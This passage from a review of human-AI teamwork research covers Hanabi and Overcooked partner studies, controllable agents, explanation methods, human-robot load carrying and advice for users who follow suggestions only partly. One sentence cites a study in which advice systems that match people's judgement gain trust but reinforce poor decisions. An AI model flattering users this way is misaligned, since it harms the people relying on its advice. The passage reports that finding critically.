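The learned agent had the best results, but overload still affected the people using it. Between normal load and overload, their reported workload rose from 2.22 to 3.19, and fluency fell from 3.67 to 3.07. Trust was highest under normal load, at 3.78, and fell under overload with all three agents. Singh and colleagues suspect that automating one task at a time is not enough when a person is overloaded.

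The ranking was different in the questionnaires at the end of each session. People rated the agent that continued to train highest on most questions about reliability and fluent teamwork, although they still reported the greatest workload with it. The averages imply that only nine people worked with the fixed agent and ten with the other, so differences between the two groups could partly explain these ratings. The study reports no significance tests for these questionnaires.

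The learned agent did not improve every task either. Under overload, the average tracking error was 26 pixels with the learned agent and 32 with the rule-based agent. But the fuel tanks were out of range for about 10 per cent of the time overall, compared with 5 per cent for the rule-based agent. The learned agent took over tracking far more often, which left the person to look after the fuel. Automating a task more did not always improve results. Of the three agents, the learned one automated the gauges and lights least, yet people responded to them fastest when working with it. The timing of the automation probably matters here, and people found it hard to anticipate. When asked whether it was difficult to tell what the AI would do next, they gave each agent an average rating between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5.

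### Who should lead when two carry one load?

When a person and a robot carry a table together, their commands are combined physically because the table moves according to the forces on both ends. If they pull in opposite directions, the table stays where it is and both strain. One can avoid this by following the other, but which should follow isn't obvious. The person usually knows where the table should go, while the robot may have a better measurement of a doorway's width and has information about its own joint limits.

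Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, built a system that divides these decisions among several parts. A vision-language model proposes a path for the load, and a geometric check rejects paths that would hit something. Twice a second, a policy trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's steps, posture and wrists to the partner's movements. A separate controller keeps the robot within its physical limits.

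The robot starts with a planned route, but the person can change it. If the load moves more than 35 cm from that route, the system plans a new one. The robot leads as long as the person goes along with the plan, and follows to some extent when they pull the load elsewhere.

The robot learned to carry objects in simulation with a partner that was also learning, in place of a person. Across nine carrying tasks, three versions trained with learning partners succeeded in 77 to 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 57 per cent for a robot with a scripted partner. The gap was widest for very long objects, where the success rates were about 78 and 51 per cent. When a person carried objects with a real humanoid robot, the pair succeeded in all the tests in confined spaces and in 80 per cent of those with very long objects.

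These experiments varied the robot's partner but not who led. They therefore support training with a partner that adapts, but do not show whether the person or the robot should lead. An agent that leads can be useful when the choice is arbitrary, as in NestRL's salad game. The destination of a table is rarely arbitrary, so it seems sensible to let the person decide where the load goes and how fast, and to let the robot keep it level and refuse unsafe steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues' robot already stops walking if the clearance around it falls below 15 cm, whatever its partner is doing.

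## Why do people prefer some agent partners to others?

People often prefer the partner they score best with, as Strouse and colleagues' participants did with the FCP agent. But preference can differ from score, as when people scored higher with E3T agents yet found CEC agents less frustrating. In other experiments, researchers have tried to find out what else preferences depend on.

### Two Hanabi partners with similar scores

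*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared a learned agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The learned agent was an other-play agent, which had trained with shuffled card colours to discourage private codes. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

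When people compared the two agents at the end, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. They also thought it was the better Hanabi player, although the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). The difference in trust appeared only in this comparison, since the trust ratings after each game did not differ significantly.

The nineteen participants who rated themselves as experienced players gave the other-play agent much lower marks for teamwork and comfort than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players expect a hint to carry a certain meaning, and one participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported a low mental workload with this agent because they had given up working with it.

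Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had done far worse with it. One scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, and another scored 57 and 28. Both chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

The study does not show that the two agents were equally good. The same person's total score differed by up to 57 points between agents, so a test with 29 people could easily have missed a real difference.

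### Visible mistakes

The same laboratory later ran a larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 241 participants played Hanabi with two of eight agents, four games with each, the first for practice. They then rated the agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities, and the researchers summed these answers into a single teamwork rating.

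The correlation between a pair's score and this rating was 0.35. It fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that played at random, so the score then accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other kinds of agent, a common measure in research on zero-shot coordination, did not significantly predict its rating.

People reacted strongly to moves that looked like mistakes. They could press a button to mark the partner's last move as questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent already had information showing that the card would not fit. Players can easily see a partner waste a life, but they may find it hard to tell whether 17 points is a good result for a particular deck.

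Siu and colleagues estimate that the teamwork rating, which goes up to 35, falls by 9 points for every additional percentage point of moves in which an agent discards a card it knows to be playable. This figure needs caution because it is based on only seven agents, which differed in many other ways. A full percentage point is also outside the range the researchers observed, since no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5 per cent of moves when playing with other agents.

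People do not dislike agents simply for being learned. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning. This form of reinforcement learning starts from a policy based only on what the game itself reveals, without any conventions, and trains each later version to play with the one before it. SmartBot and the other-play agent received comparable ratings this time, possibly because fewer participants were experienced players. Novices in the 2021 study had also rated the two similarly.

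Beliefs about a partner may affect ratings too. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on the feeling of being a team. In one of their studies, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a reinforcement learning agent. The researchers expected students to rate the person highest and the learned agent lowest, because the rule-based agent's strategy came from human play and the learned agent's would be harder to interpret. They report that the questionnaires distinguished between better and worse partners. But students learned whether each partner was a person or a program just before rating it, so their answers may reflect that knowledge as well as how the partner played. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based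 one, so it is a poor example of an agent designed to work with strangers.

### An agent with adjustable habits

Another way to make a partner more agreeable is to let people decide how it behaves. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, introduced a training method for this, which they call behaviour shaping. In their version of Overcooked-AI, each delivery earns both cooks 1 point. Each cook also receives a private reward for three of its own actions:

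r′ = r + ω₁ · delivery + ω₂ · onion + ω₃ · plating

Here r is the shared reward. Each word equals 1 if the cook has just done the corresponding action (delivered a soup, put an onion in a pot or filled a dish with soup) and 0 otherwise. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ can be positive or negative, and the agent's neural network takes them as input along with its view of the kitchen.

Suppose ω₂ is −1 and the other weights are 0. An agent that makes and delivers a soup alone gets 1 point for the soup but loses 3 for adding three onions, for a total of −2. If its partner adds the onions and the agent does the rest, the agent gets 1, so it learns to leave the onions to its partner when given this weight. If ω₂ is +1, the agent gains a point for each onion it adds, so it learns to fill the pots itself.

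Before each training game, the program draws new weights for each cook at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent trains with a copy of itself, but the copy usually has different weights and so behaves like a different partner. This way, a single network can provide some of the variety that FCP gets from a whole population. After training, a person can set the weights by hand, using −1 to discourage a behaviour, 0 to stay neutral and +1 to encourage it.

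The method requires a designer to choose, in advance, behaviours that people understand. A program could discover differences in behaviour automatically, but the person using the controls might not understand them.

### Is the agent a good partner without the controls?

McDonald and Gonzalez first compared the method with ordinary self-play. Fifty-nine people played pairs of 45-second rounds, one with each agent, and said after each pair which partner they preferred. They did this twice in each of the five kitchens. The researchers set all the weights to 0, and the participants could not change them.

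Pairs with the behaviour-shaping agent delivered significantly more soups in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and most people preferred it in those layouts. In Forced Coordination it had no advantage in either score or preference.

The layout of Forced Coordination explains why. The cook on the right fills the pots, plates and delivers, which are all the tasks that the weights affect, while the cook on the left only passes ingredients and dishes across. In the experiment the person was always on the left and the agent on the right, so the agent had trained with left-hand partners whose behaviour the weights did not directly vary.

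In this first experiment, behaviour shaping worked better than self-play in most kitchens, but self-play is a weak baseline. The experiment also cannot separate preference from performance, because people preferred the agent they scored higher with.

### What control adds

In the second experiment, 116 people played with the behaviour-shaping agent under three conditions:

- With controllable settings, people chose to encourage, discourage or leave neutral two behaviours, "Delivering Dishes" (which included plating) and "Onions in Pot".
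- With fixed settings, the program chose at random and showed its choice, but people could not change it.
- With hidden settings, the program also chose at random, and people saw nothing.

Each person played in two kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds under every condition and then a tenth round with the partner of their choice. After every round, they rated the agent on 21-step scales. The researchers paid a bonus for each soup, so people would earn less if they chose a partner they liked but scored lower with.

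The table gives the estimated effects on the ratings, measured in steps. The first two rows compare fixed and controllable settings with hidden ones at the same score. The last row gives the effect of one more delivery.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, visible settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Controllable settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
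| One more delivery | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the settings made the agent seem more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Being able to choose the settings made it seem more effective and enjoyable, and raised those ratings about as much as one extra delivery did. The researchers also compared only the two conditions with visible settings, adjusting for how closely the agent seemed to follow them. In that comparison, control added almost nothing to predictability ratings (+0.01), but still added 0.94 steps to effectiveness and 0.83 to enjoyment.

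People were also less forgiving of an agent that seemed to follow its settings poorly if they had chosen those settings themselves. For each one-step increase in how well an agent seemed to follow its settings, its effectiveness rating rose by 0.55 steps if the program had chosen them and by 0.73 if the person had. By these estimates, the benefit of control disappears once an agent's rating for following its settings is about five steps below average. However, people gave all these ratings at the same time, so someone who liked the agent may have rated it higher on everything.

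The researchers' model predicts that most people in every kitchen would choose the controllable partner for the last round. It is less clear whether they would do so because they value having a say or because they know which division of labour suits them. Holding the score and settings constant does not separate these explanations, because the same settings can suit one person and annoy another. An experiment could separate them by giving people the settings they asked for but telling them that the program had chosen at random.

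### Choosing a specialist

For the last round, people did not always choose the settings that produced the most soups. In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other combinations scored as well or better. In Counter Circuit, they were split between an agent that only filled the pots and an agent encouraged to do everything, both of which scored below the best combination. In Forced Coordination, the great majority encouraged everything, which makes sense because the agent has to do all the cooking there.

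McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people will give up points for predictability, since an agent that sticks to one job is easier to anticipate. But people had only three rounds with the controls in each kitchen before the last one, and there were nine possible combinations, so they may not have known which scored best. Having the agent handle the onions while the person delivers is also a sensible first guess for anyone who wants a high score.

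### Considerate agents in a chasing game

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, directly studied the trade-off between performance and preference. They programmed their agents by hand instead of training them with reinforcement learning, because learned agents would have been hard to run in real time in participants' browsers.

A person and an agent move around a circular field and catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each target disappears once either of them catches it, and both contribute to a team score. One version has at most 5 targets on the field and the other has at most 15, so the players get in each other's way more often in the first. The analysis covered 287 people. In each version, they played a three-minute round with each of two agents, out of five, and chose the one they preferred.

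| Agent | How it behaves | Chosen with 5 targets | Chosen with 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans the best route for itself and ignores the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target that the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but waits about as long as the person between targets | 50% | 54% |
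| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent was by far the least popular, although its teams had the highest average score with 5 targets. Omit's teams scored almost as high, and 82 per cent of people who played with both agents preferred Omit. With 15 targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher than the Ignorant agent's, but the difference was not significant. In this game, an agent could therefore become much more popular with little or no reduction in the team's score.

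Mayer and colleagues then tested what predicted people's choices. They found no convincing evidence that the person's score or the agent's score mattered, but people preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own. People minded falling behind the agent more than being ahead of it. With 5 targets, they also avoided agents that took targets they had already marked.

How much people liked an agent that held back depended on the number of targets. Bottom-Feeder was the favourite when targets were scarce, because it left the valuable ones to the person. When targets were plentiful, it wasted time on ones that neither player needed to chase. People then rated it as less competent than all the other agents, and its popularity fell.

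Scores, stolen targets and other features of play predicted 62 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Questionnaire answers predicted 84 per cent with 5 targets and 81 per cent with 15. This is not very surprising, since people filled in the questionnaire just before choosing. The answers are also less useful to a designer, who can program an agent to leave marked targets alone but cannot directly program how much fun people find it.

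### A distraction, or part of the job?

Preference is arguably a distraction. If a partner's purpose is to get good results, the Hanabi player who scored 70 points with one agent and 35 with the other picked the wrong one. People may also like an agent for agreeing with their mistakes. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes how an advice system that matches people's judgement gains their trust but can reinforce poor decisions.

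However, they also point out that people who lose trust in a system may ignore its advice just when they need it most. Players in Hanabi similarly gave up on the other-play agent. If an agent's results depend on the person's cooperation, being strongly disliked makes it a worse partner, even if it scored well in three games. Siu and colleagues add that experts are likely to be the first to use such systems in real work, and the experienced players disliked the learned agent most.

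The second view fits most of the evidence better, because the better-liked agents rarely lowered the team score much. Omit was far more popular than the Ignorant agent, though their team scores were nearly the same, and people enjoyed controllable agents more even when the score was the same. A designer choosing between agents with similar scores therefore has good reason to pick the one people prefer.

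When score and preference clearly conflict, the reason people dislike an agent matters. If they dislike it because it throws away cards it knows to be playable, more training should fix the fault. If the reason is that its hints follow an unfamiliar system, people might come to appreciate it with practice. These experiments were too short to test that, or to show whether people would eventually have stopped using the agents they disliked.

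## What do people understand of an agent partner, and do explanations help?

People can enjoy working with an agent and still have a wrong idea of what it will do. Researchers who study this distinguish a person's mental model, for example the idea that the agent always fills the top pot first, from their situation awareness. Situation awareness is what the person knows about the task at a given moment, and it has three levels:

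- Perception is noticing what is there. The agent is carrying an onion.
- Comprehension is understanding what it means. The agent is carrying the onion because the top pot is one short.
- Projection is foreseeing what comes next. The soup will soon start cooking, and someone will need a dish.

Projection depends on the mental model, since a person who doesn't know the agent's habits can only guess its next move.

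### Testing what people know

One test of understanding is to ask people to predict what the agent will do. In *RACCER* (2023), people saw ten situations with the agent's action in each, along with altered situations in which it would have acted differently. They then predicted its action in ten situations without explanations. Because the explanations were no longer on the screen, a correct prediction shows that someone has learned about the agent.

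*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) also analysed how people described an agent in their own words. Of the 46 people who mentioned that it was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen information about its rewards. Only eight people pointed out a flaw the researchers called paranoia, and all eight had seen this information. A prediction test could miss this understanding, because people can learn an agent's habits without knowing its goal.

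The standard test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers stop the task at an unexpected moment, blank the screen and ask factual questions about what was happening. The interruptions can distract and stress people, so the test may change the performance that researchers want to study.

Neither test measures how well informed people feel. *RACCER* and *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used separate questions about satisfaction, and *GANterfactual-RL* also had a control group that received no explanations.

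How well people understand an agent can differ from how well they think they understand it. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), 116 people learned about a team of rescue robots from either an animation of the robots at work or a chart of their tasks. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation, but they did not rate the chart higher for helping them understand the robots. McDonald and Gonzalez's cooking agent seemed more predictable when people could see its settings, but nobody tested whether they could predict it better, so that impression may not reflect better understanding.

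### A building partner that explained itself

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations during teamwork. A person and an agent built a house from 89 objects in the video game Minecraft. The agent could gather materials and craft some items, but only the person could build. They exchanged materials through a chest, and the person could always see the agent's view of the world.

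The agent followed two small decision trees, charts of yes-or-no questions that end in a decision. It used one to infer what the person was doing and the other to choose its own action based on that inference. The researchers designed both trees by hand, so the results concern explanations in general, not the special difficulties of explaining a learned policy.

In one experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase about the agent's current decision, and the full trees with the active branches highlighted. The game stopped every two minutes for SAGAT questions. Neither explanation improved perception, probably because people could already see both players' views. Both improved comprehension, but only the trees significantly improved projection.

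A separate group of 30 people, who had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, first built the house alone and then built it with the agent once under each condition. The researchers divided them by their solo building times into 17 experts and 13 novices.

Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the trees. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when they could see both trees instead of just the one that determined the agent's actions. The researchers suspect that experts already understood a cooperative agent's behaviour well enough, so reading about it only took time away from building.

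The explanation that most improved people's predictions therefore did not make the team faster. Both experts and novices still rated the agent with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations.

The split between experts and novices calls for some caution because the researchers made it after finding two clusters in the building times, and each group was small. They also measured awareness and speed in different people. This avoided interrupting the builders, but it means we don't know whether those who understood the agent best also worked best with it.

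### An agent that changed its mind

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied this question with a learned agent in Overcooked-AI. The agent has two layers. A manager chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and a worker policy then chooses the individual movements. The manager's choice is already in terms people understand, so the program can turn it into a sentence.

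In a pilot test, constantly giving these explanations overwhelmed people. The final version therefore gave an explanation only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or when the agent was about to add the last onion. At least six seconds passed between explanations.

Thirty-eight people played four 80-second games in Counter Circuit. They received no explanations, written explanations at the bottom of the screen, or the same sentences spoken by a synthetic voice.

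| | No explanations | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Points gained from one game to the next | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

None of the differences in score or improvement was significant, and the study was too small to detect moderate effects reliably. If the scores are averages over the four games, the figures imply that people with explanations started about 18 points behind the others and ended about 4 points behind. Fernandes and Sardinha think that explanations may help people adapt faster, but the explanations may simply have distracted people at first.

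The bond with the speaking agent was significantly weaker than in either of the other groups. Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to how the agent makes decisions. Its manager chooses a subtask again at every time step, so the agent can announce that it will fetch a dish and then go for an onion. One person with the text version noticed this and began to watch what the agent did instead of what it announced. Several others overlooked the text for much of the experiment, which is harder to do with a voice.

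The quality of the voice depended on each person's browser, and an unnatural voice could also have weakened the bond. The study had no prediction test, so it cannot show whether the explanations gave anyone a better mental model.

An explanation can accurately report the agent's current choice and still mislead someone who assumes the agent will stick to it. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest making the manager commit to a subtask for longer. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* instead leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate model on recordings of its play to predict its next few actions, which are shown as arrows on the kitchen floor. Fernandes and Sardinha cite this as evidence that predictions can improve coordination even when nobody can interpret how the agent works.

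### A partner that froze

Explanations are of limited use if the person can see what is wrong with the agent but cannot change it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example in Coordination Ring, using one of the agents that Carroll and colleagues made public.

The person put an ingredient on the central counter for the agent to pick up, which would have saved both players a walk. The agent froze for about 80 per cent of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the person instead did what the agent seemed to expect, both players walked clockwise and fetched their own ingredients, and the team scored 40. This demonstration with one agent doesn't show how often such failures occur, but it does show how little a person can do about one during play.

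In a second example, a kitchen called Optional Collaboration, soups made from both onions and tomatoes earn more than soups with one ingredient. The cooks can work separately or pass ingredients over the counter to make the more valuable soups. Paleja and colleagues wrote a simple program for each approach. Two cooks working separately scored 306, and two sharing ingredients scored 408. An agent trained by fictitious co-play scored only about 295 with its training partner. The researchers suspect that it learned to work alone because some of the partners in its training population were untrained.

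### Policies that people can read and rewrite

Paleja and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train decision-tree policies so that people could inspect and correct the agents' behavior.

This is awkward because training improves a policy through many small adjustments, while a yes-or-no question has nothing in between. Each question in the tree therefore starts as a smooth function:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

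Here x is a list of facts about the kitchen, w gives each fact a weight, b is a threshold and α sets how sharply the answer changes. A question could mix dozens of facts, so the method keeps only one per question. It also rounds y to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). For example, x could be 1 if the agent is holding an onion and 0 if it isn't. With w = 1, b = 0.5 and α = 4, y is 0.88 if the agent is holding an onion, which rounds to 1, and 0.12 if it isn't, which rounds to 0. The agent acts on the rounded answer, but training calculates its adjustments as if y had not been rounded.

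Each path through the tree ends at a leaf, which gives probabilities for whole tasks such as "get an onion" instead of single steps. Training works better with a large tree, so the researchers trained a large one and then used a program to prune it. The program removes branches the agent can never reach and questions that an earlier answer has already settled, without changing the policy.

After pruning, the tree for Forced Coordination had two leaves and the tree for Optional Collaboration had three. A two-leaf tree tests a single condition, so these policies were easy to read partly because they were so small.

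Between games, people could open the tree in an editor to add or remove questions, change which fact a question referred to, and set the actions and probabilities at each leaf. The edited tree could have up to 16 leaves, and there was no time limit.

### Fifty people and five kinds of partner

Fifty people took part, ten with each kind of partner. Everyone played four games in each of the two kitchens and aimed for the highest score in the fourth game. The researchers had changed Overcooked-AI so that both cooks moved in step, which stopped the agent from gaining points just by being faster.

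The opaque partner was a neural network trained by fictitious co-play. The other four partners began as the decision tree for that kitchen. The table shows the results in Optional Collaboration, where the comparison uses each participant's best score.

| Partner | What happened between games | Significant improvement over four games? | Best score compared with the opaque network |
|---|---|---|---|
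| Rewritable tree | The person edited the tree | Yes | No significant difference |
| Retrained tree | The agent trained for five minutes with a model of the person, who then saw the new tree | Yes | Lower |
| Visible tree | The person looked at the tree, which stayed the same | No | Lower |
| Hidden tree | Nothing | No | Lower |
| Opaque network | Nothing | No | – |

In this kitchen, people who could rewrite the tree improved from game to game and scored higher than those who could only look at it. Looking alone had no measurable benefit over having the same tree hidden. People may have understood what was wrong with their partner whether or not they had the editor, but they needed it to do anything about the problem.

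In Forced Coordination, the opaque network did significantly better than all four kinds of tree, and no group improved significantly. With the rewritable tree, scores fell after the first game and had started to recover by the fourth. In their last two games, several people with this tree beat the network's best result, so four games may have been too few to show what rewriting can achieve.

The editor also suited some people much better than others. In Optional Collaboration, participants who already knew about decision trees improved more. Usability ratings averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28, and some people rated the editor good while others rated it poor.

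People's opinions of their partners followed a similar pattern. In Optional Collaboration, they found teamwork more fluent with the rewritable tree than with the retrained or hidden one, and they rated the rewritable tree and the opaque network about the same. In Forced Coordination, the ratings did not differ significantly between partners.

With all five kinds of partner, people scored far below the 408 points that two simple programs had earned by sharing ingredients. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because the two programs were written to follow the same plan and never had to work out what the other was doing. But it shows that a team could earn far more points in this kitchen than any team with a learned agent did. Paleja and colleagues did not test how people would score with the sharing program as their partner.

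### Does a readable agent have to score less?

The opaque networks scored higher than the trees even before people played with either. Paired with their own training partners, the networks scored 403 in Forced Coordination and 295 in Optional Collaboration, while the trees scored 315 and 171. A person who could read and rewrite a tree therefore had to make up a large gap before scoring higher than with a network.

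Part of this gap may come from how the agents were trained rather than from the trees being readable. The network learned with a varied population of partners, while each tree learned alongside a single other agent. A fairer test would train both kinds of policy with the same partners.

The loss in performance also depends on how much of the agent has to be readable. Fernandes and Sardinha's agent names its current subtask in plain words, while ordinary neural networks carry out the movements. They describe its design as among the best performers with people in Overcooked-AI, so a readable top layer need not lower the score much. But this layer shows only what the agent has chosen to do. The network that makes the choice is still opaque, so a person cannot trace the reason or correct it as they could in a tree.

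On this evidence, the opaque network is the better choice for a partner that people will use once. Readability is more useful when people work with the same agent repeatedly and have the permission and skill to change it.

### Who does what, and with whom

To follow a plan that involves several agents, a person has to know what each one does, in what order the tasks happen, and whose help each agent depends on. Suppose two ground robots and a flying robot must rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. The rescue needs the flying robot and one ground robot. The obstacle blocks the way to the fire, and removing it takes both ground robots.

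The number of combined situations grows quickly with the number of robots. Even in this small example, Boggess and colleagues' 2022 method found 63 situations that the team could reach and 577 transitions between them, after reducing each situation to a few facts such as whether the victim had been found. The method then selects the most likely sequence of events by giving each transition with probability p a length of −log p and computing the shortest path. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most likely one. The method presents this sequence as a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage.

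People can also ask when robots do something, why they don't do it in a certain situation, or what they do under certain conditions. To answer a "when" question, the program sorts the situations into those where the robots take the action and those where they don't. It then finds a short logical rule that separates the two groups and turns the rule into a sentence.

If this approach is applied naively to a team, one answer it gives is that the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire. The fire has nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer omits the need for a second robot. Boggess and colleagues therefore restricted the rule to relevant robots and facts, which designers have to specify. Participants answered an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the improved explanations and 2.3 with the naive ones.

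*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, deals with plans that the person proposes. If the trained robots cannot carry out a plan, the program finds the first task that fails, explains why, makes a minimal correction and checks again until the whole plan works. For example, it might explain that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help with the victim.

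Eighty-eight people used such explanations to judge whether a new plan would work. They got 3.1 out of 4 questions right, compared with 0.6 when the explanation covered only the first failure. The test favoured the fuller explanations, because the shorter ones sometimes left out information needed to answer correctly. Yet people did not rate the fuller explanations as significantly more complete. They had no way to know how many failures a plan contained, so they could not tell that something was missing.

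### When nobody knows the order

Robots that act on their own observations are also harder to explain because their tasks may have no fixed order. Suppose robot 1 does task A, robot 2 does task B, and then they do task C together. A and B must both come before C, but either could come first. A chart that puts A before B would wrongly show that order as required.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) uses a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow between two tasks only if one must come before the other. To build it, a program goes through each robot's list of completed tasks, merges the tasks that robots did together, and removes arrows that the others already imply. In the example, arrows lead from A to C and from B to C but not between A and B, so A and B must both come before C but can happen in either order. Written explanations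 make the same distinction by separating conditions that must be met from those that may need to be met.

In a test with 20 people, participants answered on average 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these summaries and 3.1 with separate charts for each robot. They rated the summaries significantly higher than the charts only for completeness. Another 21 people did significantly better on all three kinds of question with the new written explanations than with the old ones. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven measures, including understanding and trust.

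The diagrams are compact, with 8 boxes for a team of nine robots and seven tasks. However, that team produced 100 different diagrams in 100 runs, so studying one diagram shows a person only one way the mission can go. Written explanations can also become useless when the robots act very independently. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 conditions that might matter and none that certainly did.

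Participants in these robot studies were all onlookers who answered survey questions with the explanation in front of them. The results show that people can use the explanations to work out what robots will do, but not that people remember what they learned (which *RACCER*'s test without explanations was designed to check) or would work better with the robots. The programs can summarise teams of up to 19 robots, but the scenarios described for the tests with people had only three or four.

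Some methods have even less evidence behind them. In *From Semantic Decomposition to Human-Guided Control*, Ru, Li and colleagues (2026) train several policies for recognisable behaviours and a network that blends them to track targets. The weights show how much each behaviour contributes to a decision, and a person's feedback can shift them. The reported gains are in training efficiency and stability, which do not show whether people can understand the weights or use them to predict what the agents will do. The method is designed to be interpretable, but the animation of the rescue robots also looked easy to follow and still left people with wrong answers.

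## When do people decide better or worse with an agent beside them?

Even perfect advice from an agent can leave someone worse off than no advice if they follow only part of it, as Dieckow and Murena (2026) showed in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

### Good advice, partly followed

Suppose someone can choose between a safe route with a reward of 6 and a risky route that needs two correct steps. The risky route gives a reward of 10, but nothing if the second step is wrong. Without help, this person has only a 0.2 probability of getting the second step right, so the risky route has an expected reward of 2. They sensibly take the safe route.

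An adviser that knows the best plan now recommends the better route and then the right second step. The person accepts each suggestion with probability 0.4 and otherwise does what they would have done alone. If they are on the better route, they get the second step right with probability

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

so the route is now worth 5.2. They start on it with probability 0.4 and otherwise stay on the safe route, so on average they get

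0.4 × 5.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.68

This is less than the 6 they would have had without advice. Both suggestions were correct, but accepting the first made the person depend on the second, which they were more likely than not to ignore.

The loss depends on how often the person accepts advice. With an acceptance rate of α, they can expect 6 − 4α + 8α².

| Acceptance rate | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
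| 0.25 | 5.50 |
| 0.4 | 5.68 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 |
| 0.75 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 10.00 |

People gain from the agent's suggestions if they accept more than half of them. They lose nothing if they accept none, and lose most if they accept a quarter. Dieckow and Murena's own example has different payoffs but the same threshold of one half.

### Advice that allows for refusal

Dieckow and Murena's remedy is to plan for what the person will actually do with a suggestion. If a is the suggestion and b an action the person might take without it, the task as the adviser meets it changes according to

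T′(s′ | s, a) = α · T(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) · Σ_b πₕ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, b)

The first part covers what happens when the person accepts the advice, and the second covers their fallback behaviour. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem, as with Carroll and colleagues' human proxy. In the two-route example, an adviser that solves this problem recommends the safe route to anyone who accepts advice less than half the time.

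If the adviser knows how often the person accepts advice and what they do when they reject it, the best advice is never worse than none. When the acceptance rate is constant, the adviser can always match the result without advice by recommending what the person would have done anyway.

In practice, the adviser has to estimate both. Dieckow and Murena's program, the belief assistant, keeps a probability for each kind of person it might be advising. At every step it draws several possible people from this belief, works out the best advice for each, and picks a suggestion from the combined results. It then watches what the person does and updates the belief, using

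P(b) = α · [1 if b was the suggestion, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · πₕ(b | s)

Suppose the program assigns equal probability to acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and has just recommended the right second step. If the person takes the wrong one, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the high rate and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the low rate, so the odds are now four to one that this person seldom accepts advice. If they take the right step, the odds are only about 2.3 to one that they usually accept it. Agreement is weaker evidence than refusal because the person might have taken the right step without the suggestion.

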